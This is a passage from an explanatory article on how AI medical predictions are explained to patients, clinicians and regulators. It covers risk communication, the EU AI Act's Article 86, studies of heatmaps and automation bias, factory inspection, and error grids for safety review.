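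Patients disagreed about when and where they would want to see such a result. One wanted it in her online patient portal first, because appointments leave little time to think. Another thought the patient should come to the office, where somebody could explain the chart in person. Others asked for a PDF, a secure email or access on their phones, and some wanted to share the result with a partner or relative. One stroke patient thought the prediction would have been too much to take in when leaving hospital.

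Hospitals may not be able to control when patients see their results. In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act requires health organisations to give patients access to their electronic health information without delay. A woman could therefore read that she has a high risk of depression before anyone has spoken to her about it.

All three groups thought patients would need help with the result and that a clinician might be the best person to give it. The professionals asked how clinicians would find the time, and Benda and colleagues report that most health professionals don't feel qualified to give this help.

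The names of the factors were another problem, because a model trained on hospital records uses the labels in those records, such as "thyroid preparations" (medicines for thyroid disease) and "hyperemesis" (severe vomiting in pregnancy). One patient found all the factors helpful but wanted to change the wording. Patients generally wanted to see every factor, including those they couldn't change. The professionals suggested also showing what lowered the risk, since people in medicine tend to point out only what is wrong.

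Showing the full list of factors can help patients catch errors in their records. One professional said that busy hospitals rarely keep records up to date, and a patient may be the only person who can spot a mistake. If the software wrongly counts an old diagnosis, a display that lists only diet and exercise will hide the error. A designer could meet the stroke patients' objection by putting the factors that people can change at the top of the list.

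Even the number line confused people. The mock-up recommended treatment above 30%, but one patient assumed that treatment started at 75% or 80% and asked about "those people in the middle". She also said that a score of 100 could look like a pass mark, and a mother might wonder why the doctor wanted to talk to her. A professional who saw a risk of 32% asked whether to call the obstetrician, a social worker or a psychiatrist. A list of contributions would not have helped either of them, because it doesn't show the cut-off or what the hospital does above it.

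### Trust in a doctor who uses AI

Patients may also react to the name of the tool. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,185 American adults in June and July 2024. Each person read six medical scenarios, such as a recommendation to have a lung biopsy. The doctor worked alone in two scenarios, used a risk calculator in two, and used AI in two.

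People trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. The odds of trusting the recommendation, rather than distrusting it, were 0.59 times as high with AI as with a risk calculator. For example, if 80% of people with a clear opinion trusted the doctor with the calculator, about 70% would trust the doctor with AI. AI had a smaller effect on whether people would follow the recommendation, with odds 0.84 times as high.

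However, the largest group preferred the doctor with a calculator in five of the six scenarios (46% to 54% of participants). For depression, slightly more people preferred the doctor alone. In each scenario, only 18% to 21% chose the doctor with AI.

The wording of the survey probably explains part of this. The researchers told participants that risk calculators can easily explain their predictions because they use simple maths, and that AI "cannot always explain the rules it used". But the two categories can overlap. The best early version of the depression model was a simple logistic regression, which a hospital could fairly call either a risk calculator or AI. The survey didn't test any visual explanation, so it can't show whether a good one would close the gap in trust.

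### Turning a percentage into people

A list of reasons is useful to patients only once they know what the model's output means, how certain it is and what they can do about it. They also need to know who will make the decision and how to object.

One stroke patient disliked percentages because nobody can say what 90% measures. The complaint is reasonable, since "a risk of 34%" leaves unclear who or what the 34% refers to. Specialists in risk communication often recommend natural frequencies, which count people, as in "Out of 100 people like you, 34 will develop heart disease and 66 will not." An icon array draws the 100 people as small figures and colours 34 of them, so the patient also sees the 66 who will not develop the disease.

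Natural frequencies are especially useful when a system flags a possible disease. Suppose 2% of people who have a chest X-ray have a lung nodule. The system flags 90% of those who have one and 10% of those who don't. A patient who hears that the system "finds 90% of nodules" may think a flag means a 90% chance of having one. Counting 1,000 people shows otherwise:

- 20 people have a nodule, and the system flags 18 of them.
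- 980 people have no nodule, and the system flags 98 of them.
- The system therefore flags 116 people, of whom 18 have a nodule.

The chance that a flagged patient has a nodule is 18 out of 116, or about 16%. The same calculation with percentages is:

$$\frac{0.02\times0.9}{0.02\times0.9+0.98\times0.1}\approx0.16$$

Few patients could do this in their heads, but most can compare 18 people with 98. Keeping the same total throughout helps, because "1 in 10" and "34 in 100" are harder to compare than "10 in 100" and "34 in 100".

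Neither of the two studies with patients tried icon arrays. Benda and colleagues chose a number line because of an earlier survey of more than 500 people. Participants trusted risk scores with a definite number more than phrases such as "above average", and they preferred number lines to numbers alone. These findings concern trust and preference, so a hospital would still have to check that its own patients understand the display.

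### A contribution chart rewritten for a patient

In the earlier heart disease example, the waterfall plot starts at an average of 10%, adds 15 points for age and 9 for smoking, and ends at 34%. The table shows what a patient's version could contain, assuming the prediction covers the next ten years. The test result in the third row is invented.

| Patient's question | Answer on the patient's page | Does the chart show it? |
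|---|---|---|
| What does the result mean? | "Out of 100 people your age who smoke, the model expects 34 to develop heart disease in the next ten years and 66 not to. In the general population, it expects 10 out of 100." | Only as percentages |
| Why is my risk higher? | "Because of your age and because you smoke. Together, they raise the estimate more than you would expect from each one separately." | Yes, as +15 and +9 |
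| How certain is it? | "When we tested the model, about 30 out of 100 people with a result like yours developed heart disease. The model does not use your blood pressure or family history." | No |
| What can I change? | "Stopping smoking is good for your heart, but this model cannot tell you how much your own risk would fall. Your doctor can help you stop." | No |
| Who decides? | "You and your doctor decide on treatment. The software does not." | No |
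| What if something is wrong? | "Call this number to correct your record or ask for somebody to look at it again." | No |

The rewritten page leaves out the exact split between age and smoking, which changes with the reference population and is of no use to a patient. The third and fourth rows are harder to write because someone has to test the model on suitable patients and know the medical evidence on smoking, which plotting software cannot do.

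Patients in the interviews ideally wanted to know how accurate the model was for them personally. Nobody can measure that from one prediction, because a person either develops the disease or doesn't. The closest substitute is the model's record among similar patients. A hospital should state that record even if it is disappointing, because some patients will otherwise assume the prediction is accurate for them. One patient said she would think so if the prediction was in her patient portal.

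### When a contribution looks like advice

A patient who sees "smoking: +9 points" could easily subtract 9 from a 34% risk and conclude that stopping would lower it to 25%. But the chart describes only the model's output, and a person who stops after 30 years of smoking still differs from one who never smoked. Patients could make the same mistake with a counterfactual explanation.

Patients could be harmed if they think a medicine that raises their predicted risk is causing the illness. Suppose the depression model gives a pregnant woman a higher risk because her record contains a thyroid medicine. The prescription may only be a sign that she has thyroid disease, but the chart shows the medicine's name beside a bar for increased risk. She might stop taking it, which could be dangerous for her and the baby. A page that lists medicines therefore needs a sentence such as "This does not mean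 that the medicine causes depression, so do not stop taking it without talking to your doctor."

Other factors can sound like blame. Benda and colleagues mention marital status and body mass index as factors to present with care, although both could also start a useful conversation. A woman who reads "unmarried: higher risk" may take it as a judgement about her life, when it only reflects a pattern in past records.

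### Illness, anxiety, numeracy and eyesight

Patients often see a prediction when they are least able to study it. Some of the stroke patients couldn't remember or hadn't understood what staff told them when they left hospital. One had aphasia, a loss of language, and did not know what questions to ask. Most of these patients blamed the amount of information and their emotions so soon after the stroke. Most carers had taken the information in, so it makes sense to include a carer in the conversation if the patient agrees. A copy to take home and a second conversation some months later would also help.

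Patients may not want bad news even when it is explained clearly. Some stroke patients worried that a prediction of a poor outcome would frighten people or weaken their motivation for rehabilitation, and some participants didn't want a prediction at all. Yet most patients and carers did not want staff to withhold negative results. The simplest way to respect both wishes is to ask each patient whether they want to see the prediction.

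Some of the pregnant women and new mothers feared instead that a high risk of depression could get child protective services involved. A list of factors does not address that fear, so the page should also state who can see the score and what they may use it for.

Low numeracy (difficulty with numbers) is harder for staff to notice. Rossi and colleagues asked people to rate their own numeracy and found that the odds of trusting a recommendation were 1.49 times as high for each standard deviation increase in that rating. This held across all three versions of the doctor, including the one who worked alone, so people with low numeracy may have less confidence in medical advice in general. The survey didn't measure whether participants understood the risks. Designers can still avoid putting people with low numeracy at a disadvantage by giving risks as whole numbers of people out of the same total.

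Strokes can also cause double vision or loss of sight. Red and green bars are a poor choice for people with the most common form of colour blindness. Bars that point in opposite directions, labelled "raises" and "lowers", give the same information without colour. A blind patient needs that information as text that a screen reader can read aloud. Icon arrays need text too, because a screen reader can't convey what 100 unlabelled figures show.

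### The right to an explanation in the EU

Some patients in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation under the AI Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the official online text as amended in July 2026, gives the right to a person when all of these conditions hold:

- A deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the AI system, has made a decision about the person.
- It relied on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act. Systems under point 2 of that list, which concerns critical infrastructure, are exempt.
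- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers the effect harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The deployer must then give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role the AI system played in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A patient would therefore ask the hospital or insurer, while the manufacturer has separate duties. The article doesn't require a picture or an attribution. A SHAP chart alone would probably not be enough, because it shows neither how staff used the score nor what else they considered. Other EU or national laws can restrict the right, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

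The limit to Annex III excludes much of medicine because that annex, as adopted in 2024, includes only a few uses connected with health care, mainly under access to essential services.

| Use of AI | Does Article 86 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A public authority decides who qualifies for a healthcare service | Yes |
| An insurer assesses risk and sets the price of a person's health insurance | Yes |
| An emergency department decides which patients to treat first | Yes |
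| A radiologist looks for nodules on an X-ray | Usually not |
| A neurologist predicts recovery after a stroke | Usually not |

The answer is "yes" only if the decision meets the other conditions. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk because it is a medical device or part of one. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, places the medical device regulations in Annex I, and Article 86 does not refer to Annex I. Some products fall under both Annex I and Annex III. Triage software for an emergency department, for example, could be a medical device and also appear in Annex III, and the patient would then still have the right. But a patient who wants to know why there is a red patch on their X-ray usually cannot rely on Article 86.

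### Whether the right already applies

Under the amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless a provision has its own date. The 2026 amendments postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The postponement does not cover Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. A consumer manual from Austria's social affairs ministry (Sozialministerium, 2025), written before the amendments, also gives August 2026 as the starting date.

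Section 1 of Chapter III contains the rule that makes a system in Annex III high-risk, and most of that section does not apply until December 2027. A hospital could argue that no system is legally high-risk before then, so nobody can use Article 86 yet. A patient could reply that lawmakers postponed specific sections but not the right in Article 86. The patient's reading fits the timetable better, but the hospital's argument is serious enough that a court may have to settle the question. The recital explaining the delay refers only to the postponed sections, not Article 86.

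Data protection law may help in the meantime. In the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* case, a company's algorithm had rated a woman as financially unreliable when she applied for a phone contract. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of automated decisions. The GDPR does not depend on Annex III, but this right mainly concerns decisions made without real human involvement. It would normally not cover a treatment decision that a doctor makes after reviewing a prediction.

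### How much should organisations have to explain?

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, wants the new right to an explanation to be interpreted broadly. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) calls for EU guidelines under which deployers would explain significant decisions without being asked. A deployer that refused a request for an explanation would have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time. Explanations should also be detailed enough for a person to recognise a possible breach of the law, such as a lack of human oversight, and complain to the authority that supervises the market.

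This is a sensible way to enforce the Act, because patients cannot complain about a fault they cannot discover. Suppose an insurer charges a man more because its software has confused his record with somebody else's. To discover the mistake, he would need to know which data the software used. A general statement that "AI helped to calculate your premium" would not help him.

But BEUC wants explanations to help people find out whether a system used biased data or lacked proper validation, which is more than Article 86 plainly requires. The article mentions only the role of the system and the main elements of the decision. A hospital that buys a system may not have detailed information about its training data. Companies also have an interest in saying less. In the Austrian case, the company refused to explain its decision partly on the grounds that this would reveal trade secrets.

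Automatic explanations may not suit every patient. Most of the professionals in the stroke study worried that patients already received too much information, and some participants preferred not to see a prediction. A hospital could address both concerns by giving patients a short notice that AI played a part in the decision, with the name of someone to ask and an offer of the full explanation. Patients could then ask for the explanation that day, come back for it months later with a relative, or choose not to see it.

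## What clinicians and other industry specialists need

A doctor has to decide whether to believe an AI prediction before she can explain it to a patient. Her training helps with part of that decision. A radiologist knows what a lung nodule looks like and where one can occur, so she can tell whether a heatmap covers a sensible part of an X-ray. A factory inspector can do the same with a heatmap of a circuit board.

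Specialists can judge whether a heatmap looks plausible, but not whether it faithfully reflects how the model reached its decision. They can easily make the mistake of thinking the AI is probably right because the heatmap highlights where they would have looked. The heatmap may misrepresent the model. Even if it doesn't, a model can look in the right place and still give the wrong answer, just as a medical student can find a harmless scar and call it a tumour.

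### How much a sensible heatmap proves

Suppose an AI flags 100 X-rays for a nodule, and 80 of the flags are correct. The heatmap highlights a plausible area for 90% of the correct flags and 60% of the false ones.

| | AI right | AI wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All flags | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Heatmap in a sensible place | 72 | 12 | 86% |
| Heatmap somewhere odd | 8 | 8 | 50% |

The figure for sensible heatmaps comes from this calculation:

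$$\frac{0.8\times0.9}{0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.6}\approx0.86$$

A sensible heatmap raises the chance that the AI is right by only 6 percentage points, while an odd one lowers it by 30. A radiologist can therefore use an odd map as a warning, but a sensible one is only weak evidence that the AI is right. If false flags had sensible maps as often as correct flags, which was roughly the case in the chest X-ray study by Chapagai and colleagues, a sensible map would not help her tell the two apart.

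Results for heatmaps depend on the task. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that four AI systems for diagnosing bowel polyps were more accurate when their heatmaps covered more of the polyp. A polyp is a much smaller target than a chest, so a heatmap that lands on a polyp may be better evidence that the diagnosis is accurate.

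Some researchers have already turned this into advice for doctors. In *Hierarchical diagnosis of breast phyllodes tumors enabled by deep learning* (2025), a study of an uncommon breast tumour, they told radiologists that a prediction might be unreliable if the heatmap focused beyond the tumour's edges or was mostly blue. The first rule is a sensible warning, but the second depends on how the software assigns colours. If it rescales every map, a mostly blue one may mean only that the model relied on a small spot. Radiologists who learn either rule may also start to trust any map that lacks the warning sign.

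### What hospital staff ask for

*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 16 studies of what doctors, nurses and other hospital staff thought of AI systems that included explanations. Most of the systems predicted a risk, such as complications after surgery, and most were still prototypes.

In nine of the studies, staff used explanations to check the AI's output. They tended to accept a prediction when the listed factors matched what they already knew. Bienefeld and colleagues, whose study is part of the review, report that developers hoped explanations would reveal new medical knowledge, while clinicians wanted them to confirm existing knowledge. One participant wondered whether, if a system kept listing an unfamiliar factor, the output was nonsense or the system had found something doctors had missed, which the explanation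 could not settle.

Staff in eight studies also wanted to know what to do next. Some asked for factors they could change, since a history of high blood pressure, for example, can't be treated. But most of these explanations were not designed to guide treatment, and a factor shown on the chart may not cause the risk.

Staff often struggled with SHAP charts. One participant complained of "too many dots in the plot", and another said, "I am not a mathematician". Colours also caused confusion. In a study by Fritz and colleagues, a clinician looking at a dashboard for complications after surgery expected the red items at the top of the list, but the software had sorted it by value, so the clinician had to ask whether the colour and the number meant different things.

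Van Dort and colleagues make five design recommendations, which they call preliminary. Each could also cause problems.

| Recommendation | Reason | Possible problem |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a summary and offer details on request | Staff have little time | The details may include the reference population |
| Use colour for the level of risk, with simple bar or line charts | People notice red first | SHAP charts also use red for factors that raise a low risk |
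| Put the factors that add most risk first, and group related ones | Staff can see quickly what drove the prediction | Factors that lower the risk may go unnoticed |
| Show the patient's clinical data beside the explanation, but clearly separate | Staff otherwise have to look it up elsewhere | Readers may think the model used all of it |
| Give risks as whole-number percentages | Decimals suggest too much precision | Rounded contributions may not add up to the total |

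Shulha and colleagues saw the problem in the fourth row when they tested a tool that scored how severe COVID-19 looked on a chest X-ray and also displayed the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Physicians wrongly assumed that the score was partly based on these other data. A doctor who makes this mistake may overlook a low oxygen level because she believes the score already accounts for it.

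The studies in this review are based on staff opinions, so they are a good source of complaints about a display, but they can't show whether a display that follows the recommendations leads to better decisions.

### Liking an explanation and deciding better

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The table includes only studies that measured an outcome directly.

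| Outcome | Studies | Studies with a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians found the explanation useful in practice | 22 | 91% |
| They understood it | 33 | 76% |
| They trusted the AI more | 33 | 73% |
| They made better diagnostic decisions | 34 | 68% |
| They were less likely to accept the AI's mistakes | 6 | 33% |

Many of the results on understanding are clinicians' self-ratings. When one study tested 27 ophthalmologists on six kinds of AI output, they often understood less than they thought. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and only eight studies had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' criteria.

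Even the 68% figure for better decisions makes explanations look more helpful than they were. That figure includes an experiment by Jin and colleagues (2024), in which 35 neurosurgeons judged brain tumours on 25 MRI scans. They looked at each scan first without AI, then with the AI's prediction, and finally with a heatmap as well.

| Display | Neurosurgeons' accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scan only | 82.5% |
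| Scan and AI prediction | 87.7% |
| Scan, AI prediction and heatmap | 88.5% |

The AI's prediction accounted for 5.2 points of the improvement and the heatmap for only 0.8, which could easily be chance. If every surgeon judged every scan, 0.8 points is about seven of 875 judgements. The heatmaps changed some surgeons' minds, but 31% of those changes were wrong. Comparing only the first and last rows would have made the heatmap seem responsible for the whole improvement.

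More detailed explanations can make decisions worse. Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations of an AI for breast cancer. The clinicians made less accurate diagnoses with the detailed versions than with the simplest display, and they found the detailed versions harder to understand.

Only four of the 51 studies took place in a real or nearly real clinical setting. In one, by Carlile and colleagues (2020), 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and Grad-CAM heatmaps during normal work and did not change their diagnoses. In another, by Liu and colleagues (2025), doctors at three centres graded narrowed neck arteries better with an explainable AI. The studies differed in disease, type of scan and display, so it is hard to say why only the second found a benefit.

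### When the AI is right and when it is wrong

To test for appropriate reliance, researchers have to separate the AI's correct outputs from its wrong ones. Rainey, Bond and colleagues did this in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) with 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, who looked for fractures and other problems in X-rays of arms and hands. The radiographers first answered without AI, then saw a heatmap, and finally saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage. The AI was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations.

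| Group | AI's diagnosis | Accuracy without AI | After the heatmap | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Right | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified | Wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |
| Students | Right | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students | Wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |

The heatmap alone helped very little. Both groups did better after seeing a correct diagnosis and worse after seeing a wrong one, and the drop was larger among students. The improvement was statistically significant for the two groups combined, but the drop could be due to chance. For X-rays that showed a problem, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after the heatmap, then rose to 72.4% after the diagnosis.

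The heatmaps may have done so badly because participants saw them before the AI's diagnosis. A heatmap can have a bright area even when the AI considers an X-ray normal, so participants could not know whether a bright area on the wrist counted for or against a fracture. The experiment therefore can't show whether a heatmap helps somebody who already knows the AI's diagnosis. Participants also worked on their own devices, often phones, which probably lowered their accuracy.

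Other experiments show that wrong suggestions can strongly influence specialists. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings. The researchers chose the ratings suggested to the radiologists and made 12 of the last 40 deliberately wrong. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a similar test with nine readers of brain scans, in which the AI sometimes marked a harmless blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

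| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly with a right suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated clear without AI | With a false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

In the aneurysm study, false marks did not change how often the most experienced readers rated a scan as clear. In the mammography study, even very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The results may differ because a mark on a blood vessel gives an expert something specific to check, while a rating such as "probably benign" doesn't. But the groups in the aneurysm study were tiny, and the tasks differed in other ways. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*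 (2026) describes a similar problem in pathology, where an assistant improved results overall but led users to accept wrong suggestions on difficult cases.

The evidence that heatmaps protect specialists by revealing bad reasoning is weak. Jabbour and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that image explanations did not protect clinicians from a biased model. The same year, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues published an experiment in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms. According to Ud Din and colleagues, neither heatmaps nor heatmaps with extra numerical details made the radiologists less likely to follow wrong suggestions. Rezazade Mehrizi's team had designed these explanations by hand, so the problem was not a poor attribution method. In an eye-tracking study, Nagendran and colleagues (2024) found that physicians did not look at explanations any more closely when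 the AI's advice was unsafe.

### Studies in which explanations seemed to help

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026) reports one of the highest final accuracies. Three radiologists judged 912 images without heatmaps and then again with Grad-CAM heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they worked about 25% faster. But a second look at the same images could improve accuracy and speed by itself. To isolate the heatmaps' effect, the researchers would have needed another group that looked twice without heatmaps and a third that saw the AI's answer without a heatmap.

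*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) also reports a benefit, but all the AI's advice was correct, so the explanations may have helped only by making participants more willing to follow it.

In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025), participants used photographs of faces to identify genetic syndromes. When they saw explanations with the AI's predictions, their confidence rose more after correct predictions and fell more after wrong ones than when they saw the predictions alone. Good explanations should have this effect, but the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

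Displays that make clinicians compare several possibilities may work better than heatmaps. Cabitza and colleagues (2024) showed 16 clinicians similar past cases, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In a later study, the same researchers gave ten clinicians arguments for and against a diagnosis, which also improved accuracy. A doctor who sees both sides still has to weigh them, rather than just check whether a heatmap highlights the right area.

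Explanations that name medical signs also look promising. Gulum and colleagues (2024) found that ten radiologists distrusted heatmaps for prostate MRI and saw no clinical use for them. For the same kind of scan, Hamm and colleagues (2023) reported better understanding and more accurate scoring with AI explanations based on signs radiologists use. Hamm's study had only seven clinicians and used a different model, so the explanations may not be the only reason for the better result.

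Ud Din and colleagues conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and named signs have more potential than heatmaps. However, the strongest study they cite for similar cases and counterfactuals tested 118 people who were not medical experts. Most of the evidence from clinicians comes from small groups. Similar cases also did not help the novices in Barigye's study of skin conditions.

### How to measure appropriate reliance

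Suppose an AI answers "disease" or "no disease" for 100 patients and is right about 90 of them. A hospital compares two displays.

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs that doctors accept | 85 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong outputs that doctors reject | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct final decisions | 87 of 100 | 87 of 100 |

Both displays lead to 87 correct decisions, but doctors using display A accept eight of the AI's ten mistakes. Display B makes doctors more sceptical, so they catch more mistakes but also reject ten correct outputs. Which is better depends on the harm each kind of error causes. If the AI's mistakes are mostly missed cancers, the hospital would probably choose display B.

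*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. These records show how often the AI corrects clinicians' mistakes and how often it leads them to abandon a correct decision. Recording the first decision also lets clinicians form their own opinion before they see the AI's result.

Comparing a doctor's opinion with an AI's separate opinion can be useful even without a visual explanation. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, describe a study of bowel polyps in which experienced doctors were right 75.2% of the time and the AI 71.6%. When the two agreed, they were right 78.1% of the time, only slightly more often than the doctors alone. Agreement is therefore a modest reassurance, and even less of one if the doctor has already seen the AI's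 answer.

Studies should also record what the doctor does next. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested trainee radiologists with wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. A study that recorded only the category would have missed these errors. The trainees saw no visual explanation, so it is unclear whether one would have helped.

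### What products on the market show

A radiologist can use only the explanations that a product provides, and many products provide none. Between January 2016 and October 2023, the FDA cleared 104 AI products that help interpret medical images. About 59% were triage products, which move urgent scans to the front of the queue. These give a yes-or-no flag but do not mark the finding on the image, so the radiologist has to search the whole scan.

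Most products that offered an explanation showed a location, for example with a box or heatmap. Five described features in words, such as "round", five gave measurements, one showed similar cases, and none used counterfactuals. The types of explanation that look most promising in recent studies were therefore almost absent from the market at that time.

A product does not need every kind of explanation, because different decisions call for different information.

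| Decision | Suitable display | What the specialist still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Where to take a tissue sample | An outline on the scan | Whether it covers the right tissue |
| Whether an artery is dangerously wide | The measured width, with a line on the scan | Whether the line crosses the artery in the right place |
| How mature a child's bones are | Similar X-rays with known bone ages | Whether those children are comparable |
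| Which scan to read first | A flag with the suspected finding | Whether an unflagged scan is urgent too |

Specialists may also need a warning when an image is too poor for the AI. In an ultrasound experiment by Edström and colleagues, described in the thyroid review, 20 people scanned the same five patients. The AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on who held the probe. A heatmap can look just as convincing over a bad scan as over a good one, so a message such as "Scan this area again" would be more useful.

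### Inspecting circuit boards in a factory

A factory inspector has the same problem as a radiologist, but may have only a few seconds for each decision. Suppose a factory makes 10,000 circuit boards a day and 100 are defective. A camera system flags 95 of the defective boards and 198 of the good ones. The inspector therefore looks at 293 boards, of which only 95 (32%) are defective. At five seconds each, this takes about 24 minutes.

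Many inspection systems learn only from pictures of good circuit boards, because defects are rare and varied. Their heatmaps use red to mark where a board looks different from those pictures. The cause could be a cracked solder joint, a speck of dust or a reflection, so the inspector has to decide whether the difference matters.

For some defects, a heatmap isn't precise enough to show whether a part should be rejected. Suppose a factory rejects any board with a scratch longer than 2 mm. If each pixel covers 0.1 mm and each cell of the heatmap is 32 pixels wide, a cell covers 3.2 mm. The highlighted patch could look the same for a harmless scratch of 1.5 mm and a serious one of 2.5 mm. The heatmap can direct the inspector to the scratch, but to judge it she needs the plain image with a scale, preferably beside a picture of a good board.

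She also needs to know how sure she has to be. If throwing away a good board costs €20 and sending a defective one to a customer costs €500, she should reject a board when its chance $p$ of being defective satisfies:

$$500p>20(1-p)\quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{20}{520}\approx3.8\%$$

A flagged board has a 32% chance of being defective before the inspector looks at it. If she sees that the red patch is only a reflection, and the rest of the board looks fine, she can reasonably pass it. If the patch covers a joint that only looks normal, a five-second look may not bring the chance of a defect below 3.8%, so she should send the board for an electrical test. After seeing two false alarms for every real defect, she may be tempted to pass it anyway.

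Some faults are visible only across many boards. If a supplier changes the colour of a label, the system may mark the label on every board. An inspector who sees one heatmap at a time could waste hours on these alarms, while a combined map of the day's flags would reveal the cause at once. Neither map would show the five defective boards that the system missed. Checking 100 unflagged boards at random would have only about a 5% chance of finding one of them, so the factory would learn more by sending boards with known defects past the camera.

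The factory can test the heatmaps in much the same way. It could have inspectors check boards whose condition it has already confirmed with electrical tests. Half the inspectors would see only the AI's flag, and the other half would also see the heatmap. The factory would then count how many defective boards each group passes, how many good ones it rejects and how long it takes. The test should include defective boards on which the heatmap highlights a harmless reflection, because the heatmap could persuade an inspector to pass them.

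## What regulators need to judge safety and quality

A medical regulator has to judge an X-ray system that will read images from patients and hospitals the manufacturer has never seen, whereas a factory can test an inspection system on its own circuit boards before relying on it. The regulator needs to know how often the X-ray system is wrong, for which patients, and what happens when an image is unlike those in the training data. A heatmap doesn't answer these questions, because it explains one output and they are about the system's behaviour over many inputs.

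A manufacturer could easily submit 20 X-rays that its system read correctly, each with a red patch over a real nodule, even if the system was wrong about 300 of 1,000 test images. It would still have 700 correct ones to choose from.

Even 20 images chosen at random would prove little. If the system is wrong with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ random images is:

$$(1-p)^n$$

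A system that gets 14% of images wrong, about one in seven, still has about a 5% chance of making no errors on 20 random images, so 20 perfect results are compatible with that error rate. To rule out an error rate above 1% with 95% confidence, the regulator would need 299 random images without an error, with or without heatmaps.

### Pictures that cover the whole system

One way to answer a regulator's questions with pictures is to combine explanations over a representative test set, with the same mix of patients, hospitals and equipment as in actual use. Software can calculate what share of each heatmap's attribution falls on the lungs, the corners of the image or a medical tube, and plot the results. The set should include patients whose disease the system missed. A method such as Grad-CAM can draw a heatmap for "nodule" even if the nodule score was below the threshold, although the map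 may be almost blank.

A single average over all these maps could hide a serious fault. Suppose 50 of 1,000 X-rays have a metal marker in the corner. In those 50, the corner gets 60% of the attribution, and in the other 950 it gets 1%. The average is:

$$\frac{50\times60\%+950\times1\%}{1000}\approx4\%$$

A regulator would probably not worry about 4%. A chart with one dot for each X-ray would show the 50 unusual images as a separate group, and an engineer could look at what they have in common. But combining maps can't correct an unfaithful method. In the earlier example of a model that relied on such a marker, the gradient map gave the marker a value of zero, so averaging a thousand such maps would also give it zero.

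The manufacturer can check for this by planting shortcuts. It could train ten copies of its model with a known shortcut and ten without, then ask reviewers to find the faulty copies from the explanations alone. It would have to report false alarms too, since reviewers who flag all 20 copies would catch every faulty one. Good results would apply only to shortcuts like those it planted.

Error maps show how often the system fails for different groups, usually as a grid of coloured cells. They need no attribution method. The figures below are for 1,000 invented patients who all have a nodule.

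| | Fixed X-ray machine | Portable X-ray machine | Both machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 25 of 500 missed (5%) | 5 of 50 missed (10%) | 30 of 550 missed (5%) |
| 65 and over | 20 of 400 missed (5%) | 40 of 50 missed (80%) | 60 of 450 missed (13%) |
| All ages | 45 of 900 missed (5%) | 45 of 100 missed (45%) | 90 of 1,000 missed (9%) |

The system finds 91% of nodules overall. Results by age alone suggest a modest problem with older patients. Only the full grid shows that the system misses four in five older patients X-rayed on a portable machine, who are often too ill to leave their beds.

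The grid needs enough patients in every cell. If 40 of 50 patients in a cell are missed, the true miss rate is probably between 66% and 90%. If four of five are missed, it could be anywhere from 28% to 99%. Dividing patients into many groups also produces false alarms. If a regulator tests 20 groups that don't differ, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Testing a second set of patients can show whether a cell's bad result was due to chance.

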